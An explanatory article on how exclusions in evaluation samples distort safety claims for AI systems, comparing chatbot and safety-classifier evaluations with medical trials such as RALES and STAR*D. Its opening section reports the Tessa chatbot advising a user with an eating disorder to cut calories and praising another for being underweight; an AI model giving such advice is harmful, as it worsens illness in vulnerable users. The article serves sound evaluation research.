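# Exclusion criteria in AI evaluations and transporting results to deployment populations

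## What an evaluation sample is and who gets excluded

To evaluate the safety of an AI system, developers or outside researchers test it on a sample of people, prompts or conversations, count how often something goes wrong, and generalize to people and conversations outside the sample. Every sample leaves some people out, often those the system is most likely to harm or those most likely to do harm with it. Medical researchers have long studied this problem under the names external validity and spectrum bias, and AI evaluators have started to draw on their work.

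Psychologists wrote the chatbot Tessa to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. It was rule-based, with scripted replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening survey. If a woman's answers pointed to an existing eating disorder, even a subclinical one, the team excluded her and told her how to find treatment and reach the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports the randomized trial that followed, in which 700 women at high risk received either the chatbot or a place on a waiting list. After three months, the chatbot group worried slightly less about weight and shape than the waiting-list group (a standardized difference of 0.20), and their odds of remaining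 free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high.

NEDA then agreed to offer Tessa on its website to people at high risk and to people who screened positive for an eating disorder, as The Hospitalist (2022) reported. The researchers had sent the second group elsewhere. In May 2023, when NEDA was about to close its helpline, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Many healthy adults have heard this advice without being harmed, but Maxwell said that for someone with an eating disorder, the focus on weight loss worsens the illness. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30 and acknowledged in a statement, quoted by Fortune (2023), that the chatbot "may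 have given information that was harmful".

Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had also changed the system by adding a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers. NEDA says nobody told it, and Cass says the contract covered the change. The trial had tested a scripted chatbot on women without an eating disorder, while the public version was partly generative and open to women with eating disorders. A later commentary, *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Tessa as a system that went wrong despite validation in randomized trials, but this overstates what the trials covered.

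Nobody can now divide the blame exactly between the new users and the new software, but there is some evidence that the scripts alone were unsafe for some people. Most of the 2,409 users in the study by Chan and colleagues arrived through social media rather than the screening survey. Prompted by Tessa to recall when they had felt best about their body, one user described being underweight and able to see their bones, and the scripted reply praised them. The team found the exchange in the transcripts and replaced stock praise of this kind with neutral wording.

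### The basic terms

The *evaluation sample* is the set of people, prompts or conversations used to test the system. In Tessa's trial, it was 700 women. The *deployment population* is everyone who uses the system after its release, and every input it receives. For Tessa, it was anyone who opened the chat on NEDA's site. For general-purpose chatbots, it is very large. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

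The *target population* is the group a claim is about. A developer may choose a narrow population, such as women at high risk of an eating disorder who do not have one. An *exclusion criterion* is a rule, written or unwritten, that keeps certain people or inputs out of the evaluation sample.

A *harm rate* is the share of conversations or users in which a defined harmful outcome occurs under a stated scoring rule. An *outcome modifier* is a user characteristic that changes that rate. For example, having an eating disorder modifies the outcome of diet advice. Many characteristics, presumably including being born on a Tuesday, don't change the rate, so a sample can leave out people born on Tuesdays and still support a safety claim. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that the safety of a deployed model depends fundamentally on who is using it and for what purpose, while most evaluations test isolated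 prompts with no information about the user. Applying the results of such tests to everyone assumes that users have no outcome modifiers.

### Three kinds of validity

*Internal validity* is how well a study establishes that the system, rather than something else, caused the difference in outcomes. Tessa's trial was fairly strong on this point because it assigned participants to the chatbot at random.

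*Construct validity* is whether a score measures what the claim names. The trial scored the women's worries, symptoms and new diagnoses, not the number of harmful replies. Even for the women enrolled, it is therefore better evidence that Tessa helped on average than that it never gave bad advice. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics in which a high score on olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Because the same score can support one claim better than another, the paper assesses the validity of claims rather than tests.

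*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for people, settings, systems and outcomes other than those studied. *External Validity*, a review for political scientists by Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), adds time and causal mechanisms to the list. Time matters a great deal when testing language models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined randomized trials that named the model family they tested. In 62% of them, the developer had already discontinued that family, and only half the trials gave enough detail to identify the version.

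Findley and colleagues also distinguish *generalizing* a result to the population the sample came from and *transporting* it to a different population. Applying Tessa's result to other high-risk women without an eating disorder is generalizing, while applying it to women with anorexia is transporting, which requires further assumptions about how the two groups differ. Claims about released systems often require both. NEDA meant to serve women with and without a disorder, so applying the result to all its users would mean generalizing to some and transporting to the rest.

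Either way, someone has to argue that the test results apply to actual use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that for open-ended chat, even a full record of past conversations is not enough to establish what users will type next, because that depends on the model's replies and the interface design.

### How people and inputs drop out

Eligibility rules exclude some people before an evaluation begins. An Australian trial of a chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment, *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, excluded anyone without an email address or an electronic device, and anyone whose doctor had recorded a high medical or psychiatric risk. The device rule barely weakens a safety claim, because people with no device will not use a chatbot after release either. The risk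 rule matters more, because it excludes people who could use one after release.

Others exclude themselves by not signing up. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an uplift trial, which gives some participants access to an AI system and measures how much better they do at a task. The tasks in this trial concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and a little more than 2,000 registered. Registration involved a survey about citizenship and military affiliation, followed by manual vetting. The trial has no data on the people who did not register, so we don't know whether they resemble those who did.

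Dropout removes people after the test has started. A follow-up questionnaire reaches only those users who still answer, and a user whom the chatbot has upset has a reason to stop. If they do, the questionnaire misses the harm. The report on ProYouth OZ, an online prevention programme, includes attrition in its title, *Recruitment, adherence and attrition challenges in internet-based indicated prevention programs*.

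Evaluators also filter items, meaning prompts, questions or conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply, to predict how often it would misbehave after release. This is far closer to actual use than a hand-written test. But they used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they left out Temporary Chats, business and API traffic, and every conversation with a file attached. They say their estimates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic". It is an open question whether people behave differently in Temporary Chats, but some probably choose that mode for the topics they least want on record.

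Many evaluators are less explicit about their exclusions. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely reused benchmarks and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. Five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. These benchmarks rank systems for search, recommendation and link prediction, so the figures indicate how common heavy filtering is but don't measure how much harm it hides.

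The most thorough exclusion leaves out the human user altogether. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and then to 1,298 members of the British public, most of whom had one of the same models to help them. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than the control group, who mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Tests with simulated users did not predict the failures either. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old and the gap may have narrowed, but *ChatBench* (2025) also found that conclusions changed significantly when the test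 included people.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that when people do take part in safety evaluations, they usually rate outputs from conversations they were not part of. A test with one prompt and one reply cannot detect harm that builds up over weeks of use, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) finds this gap in most existing benchmarks.

### Why evaluators exclude

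Most of these choices had decent reasons. Tessa's developers would have been wrong to try an unproven chatbot on seriously ill women instead of referring them to treatment. Part of the exclusion also followed from the research question, because a trial cannot measure whether a program prevents an illness in people who already have it. OpenAI's researchers could hardly have read the conversations of users who had declined to share them.

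Practical constraints matter as well. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that their main obstacles to studying human participants were time, funding and access to participants. A uniform sample also improves precision, because similar people give less varied results, so a study can detect a small effect with fewer participants.

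Having a good reason to exclude a group doesn't lower that group's harm rate, so evaluators should still state the exclusion. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) asks that every benchmark release list the languages, jurisdictions and deployment contexts it leaves out, because readers who don't know what is missing can't tell how much the gap matters.

### The arithmetic of an excluded group

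How much an exclusion matters comes down to a short calculation. Take a target population of N users, and let q be the share whom the exclusion criteria keep out. The included users number (1 − q)N and the excluded users qN. Multiply each number by that group's harm rate, add the two products to get the total number of harmed users, and divide by N:

overall rate = (1 − q) × rate among the included + q × rate among the excluded

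In a hypothetical example, an evaluation finds a harm rate of 0.2% but excludes 2% of the target population, among whom the true rate is 5%. Out of 100,000 users, 196 of the 98,000 in the included group come to harm, as do 100 of the 2,000 in the excluded group. The true rate is therefore 0.296%, nearly 50% higher than the measured rate, and about a third of the users harmed are in the excluded 2%.

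The table keeps the measured rate at 0.2% and the excluded share at 2%, and varies only the rate among the excluded. All its numbers are invented.

| Rate among the excluded | Overall rate | Share of all harm that falls on the excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.200% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.216% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.296% | 34% |
| 20% | 0.596% | 67% |

The measured rate is lower than the population's rate by q × (rate among the excluded − rate among the included), where q is the share of the population excluded. If the two groups have the same rate, the error is zero whatever the size of q. If the excluded group has a lower rate, the measured rate is too high. For example, a test made up entirely of hostile prompts excludes ordinary users, so it will usually overstate the harm rate in ordinary use.

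The share q has to be measured in the target population and in the same unit as the harm rate. A review that Chan and colleagues cite puts the prevalence of eating disorders at about 8% among women in the Western world, but it must be far higher among visitors to an eating disorder charity's website. To see why the unit matters, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the excluded 2% of users are heavy users who account for 6% of conversations. If the harm rate is per conversation, q is 6%, and with the same two harm rates the overall figure rises to 0.488%.

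Li applies the same identity to the gap between two models' scores, and shows that it holds for measures that average over units but fails for some popular ranking measures when the filter removes candidate answers within each question. The identity applies to a harm rate because a harm rate is an average, provided that the people tested are representative of the included group and use the same system, with outcomes scored by the same rule.

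The evaluation measures one of the three quantities on the right-hand side, the rate among the included, and usage logs or prevalence surveys can often provide a rough estimate of q. The rate among the excluded is difficult to estimate. A fixed rule gives these people no chance of entering the sample, which statisticians call a failure of positivity, so, as Li notes, no reweighting of the units that were kept can account for them.

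## What exclusions did to safety claims in medicine

In medicine, the rate of harm among people excluded from a trial sometimes becomes visible later. Once a drug is on the market, doctors can prescribe it to people the trial turned away, and hospital records show some of what happens to them. One well-documented example is the heart drug spironolactone, which saved lives in a large trial. After doctors in Ontario began to prescribe it widely, hundreds more elderly patients than expected were hospitalized with a known side effect.

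### The spironolactone trial

Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, a hormone that plays a part in heart failure. The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested the drug, sold as Aldactone, in 1,663 patients with severe heart failure. About half took spironolactone and the rest a placebo, on top of their usual medicines, which for 95% of them included an ACE inhibitor, a standard heart drug. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (Pitt, Zannad and colleagues, 1999) reports that 46% of the placebo group and 35% of the spironolactone group died over an average of two years. That is about one death prevented for every nine patients treated. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit was already clear.

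Spironolactone and ACE inhibitors can both raise potassium in the blood. Too much potassium, or hyperkalemia, can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. The kidneys normally remove the excess, so people with weak kidneys are in the most danger. The investigators therefore excluded anyone with a potassium level above 5.0 mmol/L. They also excluded anyone whose creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, was above 2.5 mg/dL or had recently risen by 25%, according to the drug's label, Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*. The American College of Cardiology's *Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2014) lists further exclusions, including liver failure, active cancer and any other life-threatening disease.

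The enrolled patients had frequent blood tests. Wiki Journal Club's *RALES* lists tests at weeks 1, 4, 5, 8 and 12, then every three months for the rest of the first year, then every six months. If potassium rose, doctors could adjust the patient's other drugs, halve the dose or withhold it. The average dose at the end was low, at 26 mg a day. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that under these conditions 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo developed severe hyperkalemia, a difference that chance could easily explain.

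### Ontario after the trial

*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues, 2004) linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 and over in Ontario. Among the much smaller group who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure, spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001, with a jump immediately after RALES was published. In this group, hospital admissions for hyperkalemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and deaths associated with it rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000.

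In 2001 alone, Ontario had 560 more of these admissions than expected (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120). For every 1,000 patients, there were 115 more users and 8.6 more admissions. If the new users accounted for the whole rise in admissions, a crude estimate is that about 75 in every 1,000 of them were admitted with hyperkalemia. In RALES, 17 in every 1,000 patients on the drug had a severe episode.

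Juurlink and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths from all causes, but this is weaker evidence of a lost benefit than it seems. There were only 115 more users per 1,000 patients, so even a full 30% cut in their risk of death would have lowered the whole group's death rate by about 3.5%, which a study of this kind could easily miss.

Many of the new users would not have qualified for RALES. *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients* (Ko, Juurlink and colleagues, 2006) studied 1,502 patients who left Ontario hospitals with a prescription for the drug. During their stay, 18% had a potassium level above the trial's limit. Only 8% were above the creatinine limit, but creatinine also depends on muscle, so a frail old person with poor kidney function can still have a fairly normal reading. A doctor could therefore follow the trial's limit and still treat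 someone at high risk. By estimated filtration rate, a more direct measure of kidney function, 17% of the patients had kidney disease in the two most severe stages.

American doctors prescribed outside the limits too. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites a US study in which 31% of spironolactone patients failed the creatinine or potassium criterion, and argues that inadequate use of the drug often causes the hyperkalemia. Giordano (2006), in *Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure*, reports what seems to be the same figure, but as the share of patients outside the criteria who received the drug. Only the first version gives the share of users whom RALES would have excluded.

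The Ontario patients also differed from the trial's in ways unrelated to these limits. A commentary for French general practitioners, CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, points out that they were 78 years old on average, 13 years older than the RALES patients. About 40% had diabetes, compared with 22% in RALES, and 15% took anti-inflammatory painkillers, which also raise the risk of hyperkalemia. Most had a form of heart failure in which the heart fills poorly. RALES enrolled people whose hearts pumped weakly, so it offered no direct evidence that patients with the other form would benefit.

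### The opposite result in Scotland

In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010), Wei, Struthers and colleagues used linked health records to check their belief that doctors in their own region, Tayside, managed the risk better. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital with heart failure, use of spironolactone rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 by late 2001, nearly five times the level in Ontario. Yet hospital admissions for hyperkalemia stayed at two or three in each of the quarters the paper cites, and blood tests showing potassium above 6 mmol/L fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients in this group.

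Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. Between the first half of 1999 and the second half of 2001, the number of Tayside patients taking spironolactone doubled from 1,018 to 2,067, and the number of potassium tests they received doubled from 5,246 to 10,534. Patients therefore continued to average about five tests every six months, which is close to the RALES schedule in its first six months and well above it later. Mild hyperkalemia became more common but severe hyperkalemia did not, as one would expect if doctors caught rising potassium early. Of the 578 patients whose potassium passed 6 mmol/L between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug.

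Thomas Hiemstra, a kidney registrar at Cambridge, disputed this reading in a BMJ rapid response (2010). He noted that the Scottish study included younger patients, adjusted for fewer factors, and grouped its data into six-month periods, which made it more likely to miss a real increase. He added that from April 2004 the National Health Service paid general practitioners to do the same blood tests. The payments may have contributed to the low rates in 2007, but they came too late to explain the results from 1999 to 2001.

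A rough calculation suggests that Tayside did not have an unnoticed increase close to Ontario's. Its health service covers about 400,000 people. If a sixth of them were over 65, an excess on Ontario's scale would have meant almost 30 additional admissions a year, and more allowing for the heavier use of the drug. Tayside had two admissions in the last quarter of 2001.

Hiemstra's last objection bears most on exclusions. Of the heart failure patients in Tayside who developed hyperkalemia, 76% had an earlier creatinine reading above 220 µmol/L, which is the RALES limit in other units. Some may have crossed that limit only after starting the drug, and nobody can calculate a harm rate from the percentage without knowing how many users were on each side of the limit. Still, it suggests that the RALES investigators had correctly identified the patients at higher risk, and that weak kidneys remained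 an outcome modifier even where monitoring was good.

Neither study separates the effect of treating excluded patients from the effects of dose, age and follow-up. That would require hyperkalemia rates for users inside and outside the limits, at similar ages and doses and with the same testing. Dose alone probably does not explain the contrast, since almost half of Tayside's heart failure patients on spironolactone took more than 25 mg a day. Less testing in Ontario is plausible, but Juurlink and colleagues, who recommend closer monitoring, do not show in their main results how often doctors tested. HCPLive (2006) describes another study of spironolactone in which only two thirds of patients had their potassium and creatinine checked.

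The pair suggests that whether an exclusion matters depends on the safeguards in use as well as on who gets the treatment. RALES tested a drug together with screening, a low dose and regular blood tests, but Ontario's doctors often prescribed it without the screening. Tessa similarly lost its screening when it moved to the charity's website.

### How many patients trials leave out

RALES was not unusually selective. *External validity of randomised controlled trials* (Rothwell, 2005) cites a review of 41 trials by the US National Institutes of Health that found an average exclusion rate of 73%. In one stroke trial, 96% of the patients who reached hospital in time for treatment would have failed the other entry criteria. Over 60% of 214 drug trials for heart attacks excluded people over 75, yet *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006)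 reports that more than half of heart attacks occur in that age group.

Exclusion criteria are only one of the filters that determine who enters a trial. Rothwell gives the example of a trial of a blood pressure drug in a hospital clinic. Fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure attend such clinics, only one of the ten doctors there takes part in the trial, and he mostly sees young patients whose condition resists treatment. These patients are already far from typical before anyone applies an exclusion criterion. Doctors then choose among the eligible patients, and trials commonly recruit less than 10% of the patients with the condition at participating centers. Higher recruitment is possible, however. GISSI-1, an Italian trial of clot-dissolving treatment, recruited 90% of the heart attack patients who arrived within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no contraindication.

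Some of the exclusions are hard to defend. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Controlled Trials Published in High-Impact General Medical Journals* (2007), by Van Spall and colleagues, rated the criteria in 283 trials published between 1994 and 2006 as strongly, potentially or poorly justified. Drug trials and multicenter trials tended to have the poorly justified ones, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Trials Exclude Patients for Questionable Reasons*. The trials most often left out women of childbearing age, children, the elderly and people with common medical problems, as Sunnybrook's *Women, Children, and Other Patient Populations Frequently Excluded* reports, even though several of these groups use medicines heavily.

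A 2025 article on drug evaluation, *Enhancing confidence in complex health technology assessments by using real-world evidence*, still describes strict entry criteria as excluding significant segments of the general population. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (2015) collects proposed remedies. One that takes little work is to apply a trial's exclusion criteria to records of the target population before the trial begins and count how many people remain.

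Readers often cannot find out who was excluded from a trial. Rothwell cites a review of trials important enough for the National Institutes of Health to issue an alert to doctors. These trials had an average of 31 eligibility criteria. The main reports published 63% of them, and the alerts published 19%. Summaries can also introduce errors. Giordano tells family doctors that the RALES trial excluded patients at high risk of hyperkalemia because of diabetes, but the drug label shows that more than a fifth of the trial's participants had diabetes.

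### Depressed patients who would not qualify

A high exclusion rate matters only if the people left out fare differently. Finding out requires treating both groups and comparing them. STAR*D, a large American study of depression treatment, made this possible because it accepted almost any adult outpatient with major depression who was seeking care. It started all of them on the same antidepressant, citalopram.

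Researchers later divided 2,855 participants by whether they would have qualified for a typical trial of a new antidepressant, and only 22.2% would have. To qualify, a patient needed fairly severe symptoms and a current episode shorter than two years, and could have at most one other medical condition and at most one other psychiatric disorder, which could not be obsessive-compulsive disorder.

| Outcome | Would qualify (635 people) | Would not qualify (2,220 people) | Everyone |
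|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 34.4% | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| Psychiatric hospitalization | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Hospitalization for other medical reasons | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

A study limited to the people who qualified would have overstated the remission rate by 7.5 percentage points, a moderate error. It would have understated harm by far more, because 56 of the 58 people admitted to a psychiatric hospital were in the group that a typical trial would have excluded. Only two people who qualified were admitted, so the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.1%, but even 1.1% is less than half the rate in the excluded group.

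Both groups received similar doses, so weaker treatment does not explain the gap. Adjusting for differences such as education, employment and length of illness reduced the odds ratio for remission from 1.60 to 1.33, so the measured characteristics explain only part of the gap.

STAR*D cannot show that citalopram works less well in people whom narrow trials would exclude, because this stage of the study had no placebo group. Those people may recover less often with or without the drug. Defenders of narrow trials rely heavily on this distinction between a group's outcomes and a treatment's effect on that group.

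### The defense of narrow trials

A trial's first purpose is to establish whether a treatment has any effect. *Randomised trials in context* attributes the poor external validity of trials to this purpose, since their designers want good evidence of an effect within the study population. A uniform sample makes that effect easier to detect. Despite their criticism, Van Spall and colleagues call selective criteria "vital" to a trial's feasibility and internal validity. There were also ethical reasons for a narrow sample in RALES, as in Tessa's trial, because nobody yet knew that spironolactone helped.

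Data from ordinary practice include everyone, but they can give badly wrong estimates of a treatment's effect. Rothwell gives an example from a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery. The randomized comparison showed no overall effect on the odds of stroke or death (odds ratio 1.02). But 62 of the patients assigned to surgery never had it because their doctors thought them too frail. Comparing the patients who had the operation with those 62 makes surgery appear to cut the odds by more than half. The two groups had similar recorded characteristics, and adjusting for these made the false benefit larger.

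*Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes a similar problem that researchers met when they tried to reproduce RALES with routine records. They matched patients on and off spironolactone by their recorded characteristics, and one-year survival in the treated group was close to that in the trial. But when they compared the treated patients with the matched untreated ones, the drug seemed to raise the risk of death substantially, probably because doctors gave it to sicker people. A randomized trial, even a narrow one, at least finds the correct direction of the effect for the people in it.

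The defense must then extend the result from those people to everyone else. It usually does so on the grounds that relative effects, such as a 30% cut in deaths, often hold across groups with different underlying risks. RALES partly supports this. The American College of Cardiology describes the reduction in mortality as similar in all prespecified subgroups, but Pfizer's label notes an apparent exception for patients under 55 and too few non-white participants to compare races. The trial also excluded patients above its potassium and creatinine limits, so no subgroup analysis could include them.

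Relative effects can also vary between settings. In the neck artery trial, patients with severe narrowing gained much more from surgery at centers that enrolled them soon after their symptoms. Surgery reduced their five-year risk of a stroke on the affected side by 19.9 percentage points at the fast centers and 7.6 points at the slow ones. Patients given only medical treatment had similar risks at both, so the relative benefit differed too, which a list of exclusion criteria would not have shown.

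### Why harms are harder to carry over

A constant relative effect is not enough to support a safety claim, because the harm and benefit to patients depend on absolute risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every group a heart drug prevents 30% of deaths from heart failure and triples the rate of dangerous hyperkalemia. The trial enrolls people with severe heart disease and healthy kidneys, but doctors also prescribe the drug to people with milder heart disease and poor kidney function.

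| Per 1,000 patients (invented numbers) | Heart failure deaths without and with the drug | Deaths prevented | Hyperkalemia cases without and with the drug | Cases caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in the trial | 400 and 280 | 120 | 5 and 15 | 10 |
| Excluded from it | 100 and 70 | 30 | 40 and 120 | 80 |

In the trial, the drug prevents twelve deaths for each case of hyperkalemia it causes. Among the excluded patients, it causes more than two cases for each death it prevents, and whether it does more good than harm depends on how many of those cases are fatal. The relative effects are identical in the two rows, so whether the drug has "the same" effect in both groups depends on whether the effect is measured in relative or absolute terms. Investigators tend to exclude people because their baseline risk of harm is high, so the balance of benefit to harm is more likely to be worse among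 the excluded than better.

Selecting who delivers a treatment can also hide harm. Rothwell describes an American trial of neck artery surgery in people without symptoms, which rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied and later barred any whose patients did badly. He notes that the rejected surgeons probably kept operating. In the trial, 1.5% of patients had a stroke or died from the operation, compared with 4.3% in similar published series from ordinary practice. Surgery reduced the five-year risk of stroke by about five points in the trial, so an additional 2.8 points of operative risk would cancel more than half of the benefit.

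Before they start counting results, some trials remove the people who react badly to the drug. Two trials of the heart drug carvedilol first gave it to all eligible patients and dropped those who got worse or had other adverse events, some of them fatal. This removed 6% of patients in one trial and 9% in the other. Complication rates in the randomized part of both trials were then much lower. This design may be a fair test of continuing carvedilol in people who tolerate it, but it understates the risk of starting it.

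For harms, even the relative comparison may fail for reasons that nobody has measured. Two trials gave the blood thinner warfarin to patients who had already had a stroke or a warning of one. Patients in the first trial had an irregular heartbeat and those in the second did not, a difference doctors would not have expected to affect the drug's safety. Bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in the second trial, even after adjustment for the patients' characteristics and the intensity of treatment. The confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 250, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

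Doctors can also take such doubts too far. Warfarin prevented strokes in every trial among people with an irregular heartbeat, and complications were less common in the trials than in routine care. According to Rothwell, distrust of those results is one reason doctors prescribe warfarin too rarely, especially to patients over 75, who make up more than 70% of people with the condition and have the highest risk of stroke without treatment.

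## Spectrum bias in diagnostic tests and safety classifiers

Leaving people out of a drug trial can hide harm, and leaving them out of a study of a diagnostic test can make the test look more accurate than it is, because the missing people are often the hardest to classify. The same can happen with a *safety classifier*, a program that flags prompts or conversations, for instance as hate speech or as a sign that the user is suicidal. Developers describe the accuracy of these classifiers with much the same measures that doctors use for a blood test.

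### Measures of accuracy

A case is someone who has the condition, and a non-case is someone who doesn't. *Sensitivity*, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of cases that test positive. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that test negative. *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that belong to cases, and *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that belong to non-cases.

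A counselor who receives an alert needs the positive predictive value, because it is the chance that the alert is real. It depends on prevalence, the share of cases among everyone tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When cases are rare, a small error rate among non-cases can produce more false alarms than true ones. A study that recruits cases and non-cases separately therefore cannot measure predictive value. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives the example of a study of spinal epidural abscess, an infection near the spinal cord, that compared 63 patients who had an abscess with 126 who had back pain but no abscess. Five patients with an abscess and one without had the classic combination of symptoms, so the study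 reported a predictive value of five in six, or 83%. That figure holds only where a third of patients with back pain have an abscess, a proportion the investigators set by choosing two controls for every case. A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts has the same limitation.

The usual remedy for a difference in prevalence is to treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the test and recalculate the predictive value for the expected prevalence. This works only if the cases and non-cases in the study were about as hard to tell apart as those in actual use. *Spectrum bias* is the error that arises when they were easier to tell apart in the study.

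### The carcinoembryonic antigen test

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many diagnostic tests proved worthless after promising early results. They found that some studies did not keep the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis. Others included too narrow a spectrum of patients, with or without the disease, which can make both sensitivity and specificity falsely high.

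In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance found in cancers of the digestive tract. Levels were high in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and much lower in healthy people, so doctors hoped to use the test for diagnosis, and perhaps for screening. Its accuracy fell sharply in studies of people with earlier cancers or other bowel disorders, and doctors kept it only for following patients already known to have cancer.

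An early attempt to repeat the result shows how much it depended on which people without cancer were tested. *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, 1972) reported results for 154 people. The test was negative in 12 of 14 healthy people, a specificity of 86%, but in only 17 of 51 people with benign digestive diseases such as colitis, a specificity of 33%. Doctors rarely need a blood test to tell cancer patients from healthy people, but they do need help telling cancer from colitis, and the test was nearly useless for that.

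The severity of the non-cases' illness may also have mattered. Another team found only one positive result among 41 people with colitis, and that person turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues point out that their patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other team's were outpatients.

The evidence on sensitivity is less clear. LeBel and colleagues detected 82% of colorectal cancers, compared with 97% in the original study, but they had trouble with the laboratory method, and an earlier version of it had detected only 65%. They found no relation between cancer stage and antigen level, although the other team did. Some of the drop in sensitivity may therefore have been unrelated to the spectrum of patients.

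### Why accuracy depends on borderline cases

Many diseases have no natural boundary, so doctors diagnose them using a cutoff. For diabetes, the cutoff is a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. A measurement that is 0.3 mmol/L too low will miss diabetes in a person whose true level is 7.1 but not in one whose level is 12. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests are more likely to misclassify people near the cutoff, so a test's overall accuracy depends on the proportion of people tested who are near it.

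They demonstrate this with two simulations. Each simulated person has a true value and counts as diseased if it is 7 or more, but the test measures that value imperfectly. In the first simulation, the values form a single bell curve, which the researchers move up or down. As the curve moves down, fewer people have the disease, and those who do tend to be only just above the cutoff, so sensitivity falls. Most people without the disease are now far below the cutoff, so specificity rises. Both measures vary by about 30% over the range of prevalences.

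The second simulation puts sick and healthy people in two separate clusters, as can happen when a study takes its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve at the same prevalence. Prevalence alone therefore doesn't determine a test's accuracy.

The effect on a doctor's decisions can be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection in a clinic where 10% of patients with cold symptoms have one. In a study comparing hospital patients who have an infection with orthopedic patients, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, so a positive result in the clinic would be right 78% of the time. In the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, so a positive result would be right only half the time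 at the same 10% prevalence.

*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured the effect in real patients. It followed 366 consecutive adults who were tested for a suspected urinary tract infection at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before seeing any results, clinicians estimated how likely each patient was to have an infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then tested the urine with a dipstick, a quick chemical test, and compared the results with a culture. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients whom clinicians had thought more likely than not to be infected, and who had many typical symptoms, but only 56% among the other 259.

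The second figure, 0.56, is imprecise. The abstract gives its 95% confidence interval as 0.03 to 0.79, but the lower limit is probably a misprint for 0.30, since an interval around 0.56 should not be so lopsided. Even so, the interval does not overlap with the one for patients with typical symptoms, which has a lower limit of 0.82.

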